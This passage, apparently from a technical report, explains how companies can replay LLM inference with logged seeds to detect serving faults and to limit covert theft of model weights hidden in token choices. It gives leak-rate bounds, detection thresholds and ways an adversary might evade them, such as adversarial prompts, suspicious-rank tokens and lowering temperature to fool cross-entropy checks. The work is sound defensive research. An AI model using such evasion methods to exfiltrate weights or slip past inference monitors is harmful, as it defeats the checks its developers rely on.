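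Requiring exact agreement also limits which hardware the verification server can use. EigenAI requires the verifier to use the same type of GPU as the operator. If a company ran its checks on ordinary processors or on another maker's chips, some of the noise would come back.

Determinism would not make the log or the seed trustworthy either. If an intruder could try many seeds and keep one for which the model's correctly generated answer happened to contain the data the intruder wanted, the replay would match perfectly.

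## Scoring a token that does not match

When a replayed token differs from the served one, the checker must judge whether numerical noise could have caused the difference. One way is to measure how far the served token was from being chosen in the replay. For software that uses the Gumbel-max trick, such as vLLM, the checker can calculate this from the logits and the seed.

### How close the served token came

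In the earlier toy example, the trick added a random offset to the logarithm of each token's probability. The software can also add the offsets to the logits, which gives the same winner:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, gᵢ is the token's random offset and zᵢ is its total. Each offset is computed from a random number u between 0 and 1 as g = −ln(−ln u). A u of 0.01 gives −1.53, a u of 0.5 gives 0.37 and a u of 0.99 gives 4.60. Most offsets are moderate, but an occasional large one lets an unlikely token win. With this formula, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability.

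One algorithm in Rinberg and colleagues' paper adds the offsets to the probabilities themselves. This looks like a slip, because the algorithm would then choose the three tokens in the toy example about 45%, 30% and 25% of the time, instead of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The paper's text and scoring method use the correct form.

Karvonen and colleagues call their score Token-DiFR, for "token divergence from reference". The checker computes every token's total, finds the largest, and subtracts the total of the token that the customer received:

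margin = z(replayed token) − z(served token)

If the two tokens are the same, the margin is zero. It cannot be negative, because the replayed token has the largest total.

Suppose the trusted model gives token A a logit of 10.0 and token B a logit of 9.9, and the seed gives them offsets of 0.30 and 0.45. At T = 1 the totals are 10.30 and 10.35, so the replay picks B. If the customer received A, the margin is 0.05, which noise could easily cause. For example, an honest inference server that computed logits of 10.03 and 9.87 would get totals of 10.33 and 10.32 and pick A.

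Now suppose the customer received token C, whose total is 5.2, giving a margin of 5.15. For an honest server to pick C, rounding errors would have had to raise C's logit by more than 5 relative to B's, and they are far smaller than that.

A token can be very probable and still have a large margin. If the offsets in the toy example were −0.9, 1.9 and −0.4, the totals would be 1.1, 2.9 and −0.4, and the replay would pick the second token. The first token is nearly three times as probable as the second, but its margin would be 1.8.

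The temperature multiplies the offsets but not the logits, so the margin has the same units at every temperature. A company can therefore compare margins from requests with different temperatures.

### Margins in practice

If the customer received a token that the checker's own filter for unlikely tokens would have discarded, that token's margin is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues replace infinite and very large margins with a fixed maximum so that a few extreme tokens do not dominate an average.

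The table shows the margins they measured on Llama 3.1 8B. The three middle columns give the margins that only one token in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 exceeded, excluding tokens the filter discarded.

| How the answers were produced | Average margin | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Discarded by the checker's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as the replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.93 | 0.04% |
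| Fault: key-value cache stored in 8 bits | 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 3.01 | 0.29% |
| Fault: weights stored in 4 bits | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.69 | 4.55 | 0.92% |
| Fault: temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.85% |
| Fault: wrong seed | 0.51 | 5.58 | 8.02 | 10.23 | 0.04% |

Different faults produce different kinds of mismatch. Storing the weights in 4 bits, a form of compression called quantization, produces many moderate margins. Setting the server's temperature slightly too high hardly affects the margins, so a company that looked only at average margins would miss it. But the checker's filter then discards about 20 times as many tokens as usual. The higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, so the server's filter probably kept some that the checker's filter dropped.

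The wrong seed produces by far the largest margins. Of the four faults, it is the closest to weight theft, because a thief who picks tokens to encode data also departs from the tokens the seed would produce. But a wrong seed affects the whole answer, while a careful thief could change only a few tokens.

### Turning the margin into a likelihood

Rinberg and colleagues express the same idea as a probability. Imagine that an honest server computes one position many times with the same seed and slightly different noise each time. The share of runs that produce a given token is that token's fixed-seed sampling likelihood (FSSL):

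FSSL(t) = P(honest but noisy inference with this seed picks token t)

The checker flags a token when its FSSL falls below a threshold, τ. The company chooses τ by scoring answers it knows to be honest. If 1% of honest tokens score below τ, the false positive rate is 1%.

Running the model many times for each token would cost far too much, so the checker runs it once and makes an assumption about the noise. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple version that assumes a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

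score = ln Φ(−margin / σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ is the typical size of the noise. With σ = 0.08, the margin of 0.05 in the example gives Φ(−0.625), or about 27%. The margin of 5.15 gives about 10⁻⁹⁰².

This version compares only two tokens. It also gives every matching token 50%, even one with no close rival, so it is a score and not a true probability. Rinberg and colleagues' fuller estimate takes several rivals into account:

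1. Compute the totals and keep the tokens with the highest ones as rivals.
2. Draw a random error and add it to the served token's logit.
3. If the token would no longer pass the filters for unlikely tokens, count this draw as zero.
4. Otherwise, calculate for each rival the probability that its own error leaves it behind the served token, and multiply these probabilities together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the results.

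The result depends on the assumed noise, σ, for which Rinberg and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1. The bell curve can also badly underestimate how often large errors occur. With σ = 0.08, a margin above 1.93 should never occur in practice, but the table shows that about one honest Llama token in 10,000 exceeded it. A company should therefore set τ from measured scores and not take the calculated probabilities literally.

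Karvonen and colleagues found that the likelihood score improved detection modestly at most, mainly for bugs, and they kept the plain margin as their default. A score that records only whether the tokens match did worse.

### Other ways of choosing tokens

With the inverse probability transform, there are no totals to compare, so the checker measures how close the random number u was to the served token's segment of the probability line. If that segment runs from a to b, the score is:

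score = ln[Φ((b − u) / σ) − Φ((a − u) / σ) + ε]

This is the logarithm of the area inside the segment under a bell curve centred on u. The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

In the toy example, the boundary between the first two tokens is at 0.665. With u = 0.70 and σ = 0.02, the second token has a likelihood of 96%, the first 4%, and the third almost zero. If u were 0.78, further from the boundary, the first token's likelihood would fall to about four in a billion.

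Here σ describes errors on the probability line, not errors in the logits. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities, so the company may have to adjust σ or the scores for each temperature. The margin for the Gumbel-max trick doesn't need this adjustment.

For samplers with no convenient formula, Karvonen and colleagues propose a simulation. The checker adds random noise to the 100 highest logits, runs the sampler with the logged seed, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The likelihood is the share of runs that produce the served token. They found that this often performs almost as well as a formula, but it cannot distinguish very unlikely tokens from each other. Tokens with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion will probably both appear zero times in 1,000 runs.

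Simulation could also help with speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens to the large model. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check for one common version but have not tested it. The inference server would record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected draft, or an extra token the large model added after accepting all the drafts. The checker would replay both models and score each token by the rule for its type. An intruder who controls the inference server could falsify these records, which might make more tokens look acceptable.

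### When honest tokens look impossible

Rinberg and colleagues found a calibration fault in their FSSL estimate for the Gumbel-max trick. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, tied with many tokens the model would almost never choose. If such honest tokens were scattered at random, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one, so a company could not raise an alarm every time one appeared.

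The filters are a likely cause. A common filter, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit, and discards the rest. In the toy example, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.90997. If the limit is 0.91, the filter keeps the third token. If noise raises the combined probability of the first two to 0.91001, the filter discards the third token, and its likelihood before the seed is known drops from 9% to zero. An honest server could therefore send a token to which the checker assigns zero likelihood.

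Karvonen and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker's filter discarded 0.01% of honest tokens when the server and checker had the same set-up, 0.11% to 0.12% when the answers came from other vLLM set-ups, and 0.24% with the Hugging Face software.

Rinberg and colleagues' remedy is to look also at the token's rank by raw logit, before the software applies the temperature, the filters or the offsets. Most honest tokens rank near the top, typically within the first 16. The checker uses this rank and the FSSL to sort tokens into three classes, where R is a cutoff that the company chooses:

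| Class | FSSL | Rank by raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | τ or higher | Any |
| Suspicious | Below τ | Within the top R |
| Dangerous | Below τ | Below the top R |

Suppose R is 8. In the earlier example, token A narrowly lost to B, so A is safe. A token with the third-highest logit, 9.5, and an offset of −1.2 has a total of 8.3 and a margin of 2.05. That margin is hard to explain by noise, but the token's logit is still near the top, so the token is suspicious. Token C's total of 5.2 could come from a logit of 4.0 and an offset of 1.2. If 200 other tokens have higher logits, C is dangerous.

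The third token in the top-p example would be suspicious, so the company can count such tokens over time without treating each one as an emergency. Using rank also limits a thief, who can choose from at most R tokens at each position without producing a dangerous one.

According to Rinberg and colleagues, adding the rank reduces the possible leak at any threshold without increasing false positives. Part of this improvement comes from counting honest tokens as false positives only if they fall in the dangerous class, not the suspicious class. Their main results include only settings that put fewer than 0.5% of tokens in the suspicious class. That is still up to 5,000 tokens per million, so the company needs a sensible rule for handling them.

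Rinberg and colleagues note that a company could train a simple statistical model to combine the FSSL and the rank into one score, instead of using them to produce fixed classes.

### How many tokens reveal a fault

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether margins can distinguish faulty set-ups from honest ones. They used the answers from their match-rate experiment and added some generated at a temperature of 1.1, which made nine set-ups for each of the three models. They report about a million output tokens per set-up, although their tables list roughly 400,000 to 800,000.

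They drew random batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens from each set-up and averaged the margins in each batch. They used half the tokens to set up the detector and the other half to test it. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC for 4-bit weights reached 0.9993 with 300 tokens. This is the basis for the paper's headline claim that 300 tokens are enough. The ordinary AUC, however, includes thresholds that would falsely accuse many honest batches. Karvonen and colleagues also calculated a stricter version that allows false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches:

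| Tokens in each batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

By this standard, 300 tokens give good but imperfect detection of 4-bit weights, and 1,000 are enough. Detecting the 8-bit cache takes several thousand. On the two smaller models, Karvonen and colleagues needed about 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 for the 8-bit cache.

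Small faults take many tokens to find because they rarely change the chosen token. Even with an 8-bit cache, about 96% or 97% of tokens match the replay. A matching token has a margin of zero whether or not the server is faulty, so all the evidence comes from the few tokens that differ.

These counts may be optimistic for real audits. The researchers drew tokens at random from across the answers, but an auditor usually receives whole answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that mismatches cluster in some answers, which suggests that 300 tokens from one answer are less informative than 300 from many.

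If the maximum margin is high, a few honest outliers can hide a small, widespread fault, but if it is low, a rare but serious error counts for little. Karvonen and colleagues found that capping margins at the 99.9th percentile of honest margins worked well for detecting quantization, while the 99.999th percentile was better for rare bugs. Choosing the right cap could reduce the number of tokens needed for detection more than fivefold.

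### Rare sampling bugs

Sampling bugs can go unnoticed for a long time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. It kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, and for weeks the service sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts or made obvious syntax errors in code.

To test such cases, they built two artificial bugs, each affecting 1% of tokens. For those tokens, one bug made the sampler pick uniformly at random from the model's top two candidates, and the other made it pick from the top 32.

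The average margin revealed both bugs on Llama 3.1 8B with fairly small batches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed the top-two bug when the honest answers came from several machines. That bug often picks the token the model would have chosen anyway, so it affects fewer than 1% of tokens, and ordinary noise hides it in the average.

The plain average of the margins diluted the evidence of the top-two bug. Karvonen and colleagues instead set every margin below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, so that only the largest ones counted. With 10,000 tokens, they could then detect the bug perfectly, even with false alarms limited to 1%.

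The top-32 bug is easier to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker's filter discarded 0.94% of tokens, close to the 1% that the bug affected and about eight times the rate in honest answers from other vLLM machines. A company could find this kind of bug by counting discarded tokens.

### What a score without the seed can miss

Cross-entropy is a simpler score, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the trusted model assigns to the served token, so an unlikely token scores high. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy over the tokens. The checker needs the model and the text to compute either score, but not the seed.

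That makes cross-entropy easy to use, but it cannot detect whether the server used the correct seed. On Llama 3.1 8B, cross-entropy averaged 0.50 for honest answers and 0.51 for answers with the wrong seed.

A dishonest provider can also hide a cheaper model from this test by lowering its temperature. On Llama 3.1 8B, storing the weights in 4 bits raised the average cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.56, because the compressed model produced slightly less probable tokens. Karvonen and colleagues then lowered its temperature to 0.89 to cancel the increase. A lower temperature favours probable tokens, so the average fell and the cross-entropy detector did little better than guessing.

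The margins still revealed the change. The checker replayed the answers at the correct temperature, so the false temperature added further deviations and raised the average margin from 0.04 to 0.05. The adjustment that hid the change in the cross-entropy scores made it slightly easier to detect from the margins.

Cross-entropy is still useful as a second test. It detected both the temperature change and the top-two bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B in the cases where the average margin failed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several scores side by side, since they all use the same logits and require little extra computation. They suggest cross-entropy as a fallback when no seed is available, but estimate that it needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to find faults such as quantization.

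Cross-entropy also depends heavily on the subject. A list of random numbers has much higher cross-entropy than a list of consecutive numbers, even if the server produced both correctly. A change in what customers ask for could therefore look like a fault.

### When the checker uses different hardware

Matching the checker's hardware and software to the server's made almost no difference for the two smaller models but a large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When both sides used vLLM on one H200, the average margin revealed every fault within a few thousand tokens, including the small temperature change and the top-two bug.

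The results in the table of batch sizes come from a harder test, in which the honest answers came from several vLLM set-ups. Honest answers therefore varied more, which hid the temperature change. The strict AUC for detecting that change was 0.498 even with 10,000 tokens, no better than guessing. Adding answers from the Hugging Face software also made the 8-bit cache hard to detect. 4-bit weights and a wrong seed remained easy to detect in every case.

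Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face answers from their main analysis as too noisy, but they could have questioned the answers from a single A100 for the same reason. The top 0.1% of tokens from the A100 had margins above 4.0, compared with 1.8 for the 8-bit cache. The detector could still separate the two, probably because capping the margin reduced the weight of the A100's outliers and the 8-bit cache produced more mismatches overall.

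They suggest a simpler way to decide how much noise to accept. The company picks a deviation it considers harmless, such as an 8-bit cache, measures its scores, and flags anything worse. This is reasonable for checking quality, because customers may not notice such a small change, but it is riskier for preventing theft. If the honest servers are much less noisy than that, a thief can make changes that a stricter limit would have detected. A security team would do better to set the limit as low as its own honest answers allow.

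### Checking public services without a seed

At a temperature of zero, the offsets disappear from the formula and the model always picks the token with the highest logit. The margin is then the gap between the highest logit and the served token's logit, so an outsider can calculate it without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this margin to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts and checked about 500,000 tokens against their own copy of the model.

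Groq's scores fell between those of the full-precision model and one with an 8-bit cache, which is consistent with the near-full precision it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit model, and its scores were close to those of one. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A service with a high score differs from the reference, but its answers are not necessarily worse.

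A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the full model only for requests at temperature zero. Checking ordinary requests requires the seed and the sampling rules, and outsiders also need the weights. The abstract of Karvonen and colleagues' 2026 conference version describes Token-DiFR as a method for open-weight models. A company that audits its own service already has the seed, the sampling rules and the weights.

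### Reproducing the rounding exactly

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that mismatches between machines come from rounding decisions that a program can predict and reproduce by simulating the GPU. According to the paper, vLLM and Hugging Face's software can give repeatable results without the settings that slow them down, if the checker has the right information about the original run.

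The motive is the same concern about tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* points out that if auditors accept approximate matches, a covert adversary can use the allowed variation for steganography. If simulating a GPU works at commercial scale, a verification server with different chips could require an exact match instead of judging how much noise is plausible. The inference log would need more detail, presumably including how the server batched its requests, and the simulation might be slow. A company could perhaps reserve it for answers already flagged by scores that take less compute.

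## How much information can still leave unnoticed

Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much data any scheme could hide in the mismatches that a checker tolerates as noise, if every token had to pass the check. Their figures are therefore upper limits, and a real thief would probably manage less.

### The theft as a game

Their starting point is a game between a thief and a warden, the program that decides whether to flag an answer. The thief is really two people who can agree on a plan beforehand: a sender who controls the inference server, and a receiver outside. One round goes like this:

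1. The rules of the game supply n random bits to steal and a random sampling seed.
2. The sender sees both and writes an answer of at most ℓ tokens.
3. The warden checks the answer against the seed. If it flags the answer, the thief loses.
4. Otherwise, the receiver reads the answer and tries to recover the bits. The thief wins only if all n are right.

In one version of the game the receiver also knows the seed. In the other the receiver does not, which makes decoding harder.

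The random bits represent the model's weights, assuming the weights can't be compressed further. If a thief can compress them first, n is the compressed size.

We can judge a warden by two numbers, α and ε. α is the largest share of honest answers it flags. ε is the most by which any thief's chance of success can exceed 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of success by blind guessing. Neither number means much alone, since a warden that flags everything would have an ε of zero but be useless.

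In the game, the receiver has an exact copy of the model's probabilities, which favors the thief. Rinberg and colleagues give two ways this could happen without the thief already having the model they want to steal. The receiver may have a stolen copy of a small model that the company also serves, and use that model's answers to carry the weights of a larger one. Or the receiver may have trained an imitation that predicts the large model closely on a narrow set of prompts.

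However, the game excludes signals such as the timing of an answer, and it treats the prompt as fixed.

### What an accepted token can carry

The admissible set at a position contains every token that the checker would accept there. If the set has only one token, the sender has no choice and can convey nothing. Two tokens allow a choice between two messages, which is one bit, and four tokens allow two bits. In general:

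bits carried at position t ≤ log₂ |Aₜ|

Here |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in the admissible set. The limit for a whole answer is the sum of the limits at each position. Suppose a 500-token answer has 470 positions with one admissible token, 24 with two and 6 with four. The answer can carry at most 24 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 36 bits, or 0.072 bits per token.

This limit does not depend on how accurate the suspicion score is, because the thief can choose only from the tokens the checker accepts.

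The company can shrink the sets by using a stricter threshold, but this causes more false alarms. In the earlier example, the replay gave token A a total of 10.30 and token B 10.35. A checker that accepts margins up to 0.1 allows both tokens, so a thief can leak one bit through the choice between them. A limit of 0.04 allows only B and prevents this leak, but the checker will then also flag an honest server that picked A because of rounding.

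*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same principle to agreements between parties who do not trust each other's hardware. One party has to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for results from an undeclared computation.

### The measured limit

To measure how large the admissible sets are in practice, Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two Llama models and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, answered each prompt in up to 500 tokens. The researchers replayed the answers under many combinations of threshold and assumed noise. For each combination, they calculated the average number of bits a thief could send per token and the share of honest tokens the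 checker would wrongly flag.

In the main result, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the leak rate fell below 0.5% of the maximum. The maximum is the number of bits needed to pick out any token in the vocabulary, about 17 for these models, so 0.5% is about 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 500-token answer. A thief who could otherwise have used all 17 bits would need more than 200 times as many tokens to leak the same amount of data.

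The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01% of tokens, while the researchers' summary gives about 0.01%. The difference hardly matters because the rate is only a rough estimate. The experiment produced at most 250,000 tokens per model, and 0.01% of those is 25. The researchers also appear to have picked the best settings using the same answers they report results on, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.

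With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰).

Rinberg and colleagues found that longer prompts, of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, made the trade-off between leaks and false alarms only slightly worse.

### The limit depends on counting suspicious tokens

The 0.01% counts only dangerous tokens, not the suspicious ones, which may make up a further 0.5%. With the headline setting's rank cutoff of 8, the leak calculation treats the three classes differently:

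| Class of the honest token | Bits counted at that position |
|---|---|
| Safe | log₂ of the size of the admissible set |
| Suspicious | log₂ 8 = 3 |
| Dangerous | log₂ of the vocabulary size, about 17 |

The calculation uses the class of the token that an honest server sent. This amounts to assuming that a thief sends suspicious tokens only where an honest server would have. The calculation therefore counts zero bits at a position where the honest server's token was safe and had no rivals, even though a thief could have sent a suspicious token there.

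If the company ignored suspicious tokens, a thief could use up to 3 bits at every position, and the slowdown would be about 6-fold (17 / 3) instead of 200-fold.

Limiting suspicious tokens to the honest rate reduces the possible leak a great deal, but not quite to the original figure, because a thief can still choose where to put them. At a rate of 0.5%, the choice of positions can carry up to 0.045 bits per token, and the choice among seven alternatives at each position adds about 0.014. In the original calculation, suspicious tokens account for at most 0.015 bits. Replacing that with the combined 0.059 raises the limit from 0.08 to roughly 0.12 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues do not make this calculation, and a thief would find it hard to use all of that capacity.

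Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated a thief who did not know the seed and hid an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, depending on the model. Although this is more than 0.08, an alarm that went off only for dangerous tokens missed every simulated attack, because the thief's tokens all ranked near the top and so were suspicious at worst. The researchers' own method, which adds up evidence over many answers, caught the thief quickly.

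### When the thief chooses the prompts

The measured leak rates come from ordinary conversations, but an outside accomplice can choose prompts that lead to less predictable answers. Rinberg and colleagues left the effect of such prompts on the leak rate as an open question, which Kezins (2026) tested in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*.

The study first repeated the original measurement on six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 150 ordinary prompts and three seeds. The leak rate was 0.067 to 0.119 bits per token, and the slowdown was 146 to 254 times. The original slowdown of about 200 times generally held up, but Qwen3-30B, the model behind that figure, had the smallest slowdown, at 146 times. Kezins defines the admissible set slightly differently, as all tokens whose totals are within a fixed distance of the winner's, which may explain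 some of the gap.

With prompts designed to make the answers as unpredictable as possible, the leak rate rose to between 0.145 and 0.286 bits per token and the slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times. A company that sets its threshold using ordinary conversations would therefore underestimate a determined thief's leak rate by a factor of about two.

The seed still determines most of the choices, which limits the damage. In an informal test, a member of Rinberg's team gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked for one more. Over ten attempts at temperature zero, the model gave only two different answers.

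Kezins recommends setting the threshold at each position according to how unpredictable the text is there. A stricter threshold for unpredictable text would shrink the admissible sets, but it would probably also cause more false alarms, since near-ties are more common in such text even when the output is honest. A company could instead keep the threshold and look more closely at accounts whose answers have unusually many positions with more than one admissible token.

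Even with a fixed prompt, a thief can influence how many positions are open. Each token they choose becomes part of the context for the next, so they can steer towards sentences that leave more choices later. The researchers measured admissible sets along the path an honest server took. Other acceptable paths may have larger sets, so the averages above are good estimates but not strict guarantees.

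### What the theorems guarantee

Rinberg and colleagues also prove three theorems about the game. The first, Theorem 5.1, covers the hardest case, in which both the sender and the receiver know the seed. The warden measures how surprising the whole answer is, given the seed, and flags it if the average exceeds r bits per token. An answer of ℓ tokens that passes has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓr) under honest inference. Since probabilities sum to at most 1, at most 2^(ℓr) such answers can pass, so a thief can send at most ℓr bits.

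With r = 0.08 and 500 tokens, at most 2⁴⁰ answers pass. If the thief has to send 50 bits in one answer, the theorem limits the chance of success to about 2⁴⁰ / 2⁵⁰, or one in a thousand.

The theorem also gives a limit for false alarms, but it is useless in practice. Every flagged answer has a probability below 2^(−ℓr), and there are |𝒯|^ℓ possible answers, where |𝒯| is the size of the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives:

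α = |𝒯|^ℓ × 2^(−ℓr)

For a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, r = 0.08 and ℓ = 500, the formula gives about 2^8,267, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. The formula gives a value below 1 only if r is greater than 16.6 bits, which would let almost any text through. A company therefore has to measure its false alarms on honest answers.

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 cover a receiver who does not know the seed. Both use a simplified checker that, independently at each position, accepts only one token with probability 1 − p and q tokens with probability p. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments.

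That value of p looks low, although it seems to fit the mismatch rates of 0.40% to 1.75% that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured. Those rates understate the share of open positions, because an honest server often sends the expected token even at a near-tie. If each open position has two admissible tokens, Kezins's leak rates for ordinary prompts imply that 7% to 12% of positions are open.

#### Theorem 5.3: a limited number of attempts

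If a fraction p of positions are open and each carries log₂ q bits, the average is p × log₂ q, or 0.02 bits per token. A sender could try to beat the average by generating many candidate answers and sending one that happened to have more open positions. Theorem 5.3 therefore limits the number of attempts, which a company could enforce by requiring the server to produce tokens at some minimum speed. The random numbers for each token must also depend on the tokens before it, so that the sender cannot work them all out in advance. The limit is then:

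(p + δ) × log₂ q bits per token

The extra δ allows for luck. The paper says only that the chance of exceeding this limit shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. Its supporting lemma makes it possible to put numbers on that, with N attempts and p′ = p + δ:

chance ≤ N × e^(−ℓD), where D = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

For a 500-token answer and a limit of 0.04 bits per token, one attempt has at most a 1.9% chance of exceeding the limit, so there is no guarantee after 53 attempts. With a limit of 0.08 bits, the chance is at most about 3.5 in a million, even over a million attempts. The guarantee is much stronger for longer answers, and at 5,000 tokens the 0.04-bit limit holds against a million attempts with near certainty. For answers of ordinary length, the theorem therefore supports a limit closer to 0.08 than to 0.02, even if p really is 0.02.

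#### Theorem 5.2: one random number at a time

Theorem 5.2 assumes a stricter arrangement. A trusted system releases the random numbers for the next token only after the sender has committed to the current one. The sender cannot look ahead or try again, so the leak should be smaller than in Theorem 5.3, and Rinberg and colleagues present it that way. But the formula they print is:

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1)

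The function h is the binary entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an event with the given probability. For p = 0.02 and q = 2, the formula gives 1 − 0.14 − 0, or about 0.86 bits per token. That is 43 times the 0.02 bits from the supposedly weaker theorem.

The formula seems to contain a slip. It describes a channel that changes the sender's symbol into a different one 98% of the time. With two symbols, such a channel is almost perfect, because the receiver can simply read every bit as its opposite. At a forced position, however, the seed determines the token without regard to the sender's message. If that token looks uniformly random to the receiver, it will match what the sender wanted in one case out of q. The error rate is therefore:

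e = (1 − p)(q − 1) / q

In the example, e is 0.49 and the capacity log₂ q − h(e) − e log₂(q − 1) is about 0.0003 bits per token. With p = 0.1, the capacity is about 0.007. These corrected values are calculated from the paper's model and do not appear in the paper. They restore the expected order of the two theorems. A sender who can see the open positions in advance can fit the message to them, but one who discovers each position only on reaching it sends mostly noise.

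Both theorems also require a seed longer than the answer's maximum information content, about 8,300 bits (1 KB) for 500 tokens. More importantly, they assume the receiver cannot get the seed. An intruder on the inference server normally sees the seed, so a company should rely on Theorem 5.1 unless it has built something specifically to keep the seed from the receiver.

### Two hundred times slower than what?

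The 200-fold slowdown is measured against a thief who can use all 17 bits of every token. That thief's output would be gibberish, which even a crude perplexity filter would detect. A fairer baseline is a thief who already has to write natural text.

Based on the compression results described earlier, that thief could send about 1.5 to 3 bits per token. A leak rate of 0.08 bits per token is about 19 to 38 times lower.

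The true reduction may be smaller still, because a model predicts its own answers better than another model predicts real chat logs. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, honest answers from Llama 3.1 8B had an average cross-entropy of 0.50, which converts to 0.72 bits per token. A thief whose text had to match that model's normal output could send at most this much on average, and verification would reduce that by a factor of about 9. The factor depends on the prompts, since requests for stories allow more varied answers than requests for facts.

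For a company that already filters its text well, replay therefore probably slows theft by a factor of 10 to 40. That is still a large gain, and the theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn implies that a filter cannot guarantee it. The 0.08 bits that could still leave determine how long a theft takes, and this comparison does not change them.

### From leak rates to days

In Brown and colleagues' formula for the days needed to steal a model, s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Here s is the leak rate divided by 17 bits, so a leak rate of 0.08 bits per token gives an s of about 0.5%.

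1 TB is a realistic size for a large model. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that current models can have trillions of parameters, and a trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 TB. The table assumes that a service sends 1 TB of tokens a day, at 17 bits per token, and that every token carries hidden data. The last column also assumes that the thief first compresses the weights 16-fold.

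| Situation | Bits per token | Time to steal 1 TB | With 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check on the text | 17 | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Text has to look natural | 0.72 to 1.5 | 11 to 24 days | 17 hours to 1.5 days |
| Replay, with the thief's prompts on the worst model | 0.286 | 60 days | 4 days |
| Replay, with ordinary prompts on the same model | 0.119 | 140 days | 9 days |
| Replay, at the original headline rate | 0.08 | 210 days | 13 days |
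| Highest rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B that went unnoticed in simulation | 0.03 | 570 days | 35 days |

The bottom row shows the attack by a thief who knew the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' detector missed this attack across 250 answers, but a real theft would involve billions of answers, so even weak evidence might eventually build up.

Compressing the weights affects how long a theft takes more than the choice between 0.08 and 0.119 bits does. Before the experiments by Brown and colleagues, Brown and Mazeika argued in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that compressing weights up to 16-fold could cut a theft from months to days. The right-hand column is consistent with their argument.

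The table describes the worst case, in which accomplices receive every answer. If they receive only 1% of the traffic, every time in the table is 100 times as long, so the theft would take about 58 years at the headline rate, or 3.6 years with compression. Limiting how much each account can receive therefore slows the theft as much as lowering the leak rate does, and the two effects multiply.

The times roughly double if traffic is measured as ordinary English text. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, or 32 bits, so 1 TB contains only about half the number of tokens used in the table.

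### Small secrets

All these delays depend on the size of the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes the point that weights may be much easier to secure than most files because they are so big, and contrasts them with dissidents' emails and source code. At 0.08 bits per token, a thief would need:

| What the thief wants | Size | Tokens | Answers of 500 tokens |
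|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 3,200 | 7 |
| A customer's prompt of 2 KB | 16,000 bits | 200,000 | 400 |
| 1 MB of source code | 8 million bits | 100 million | 200,000 |
| The weights of a 1 TB model | 8 trillion bits | 100 trillion | 200 billion |

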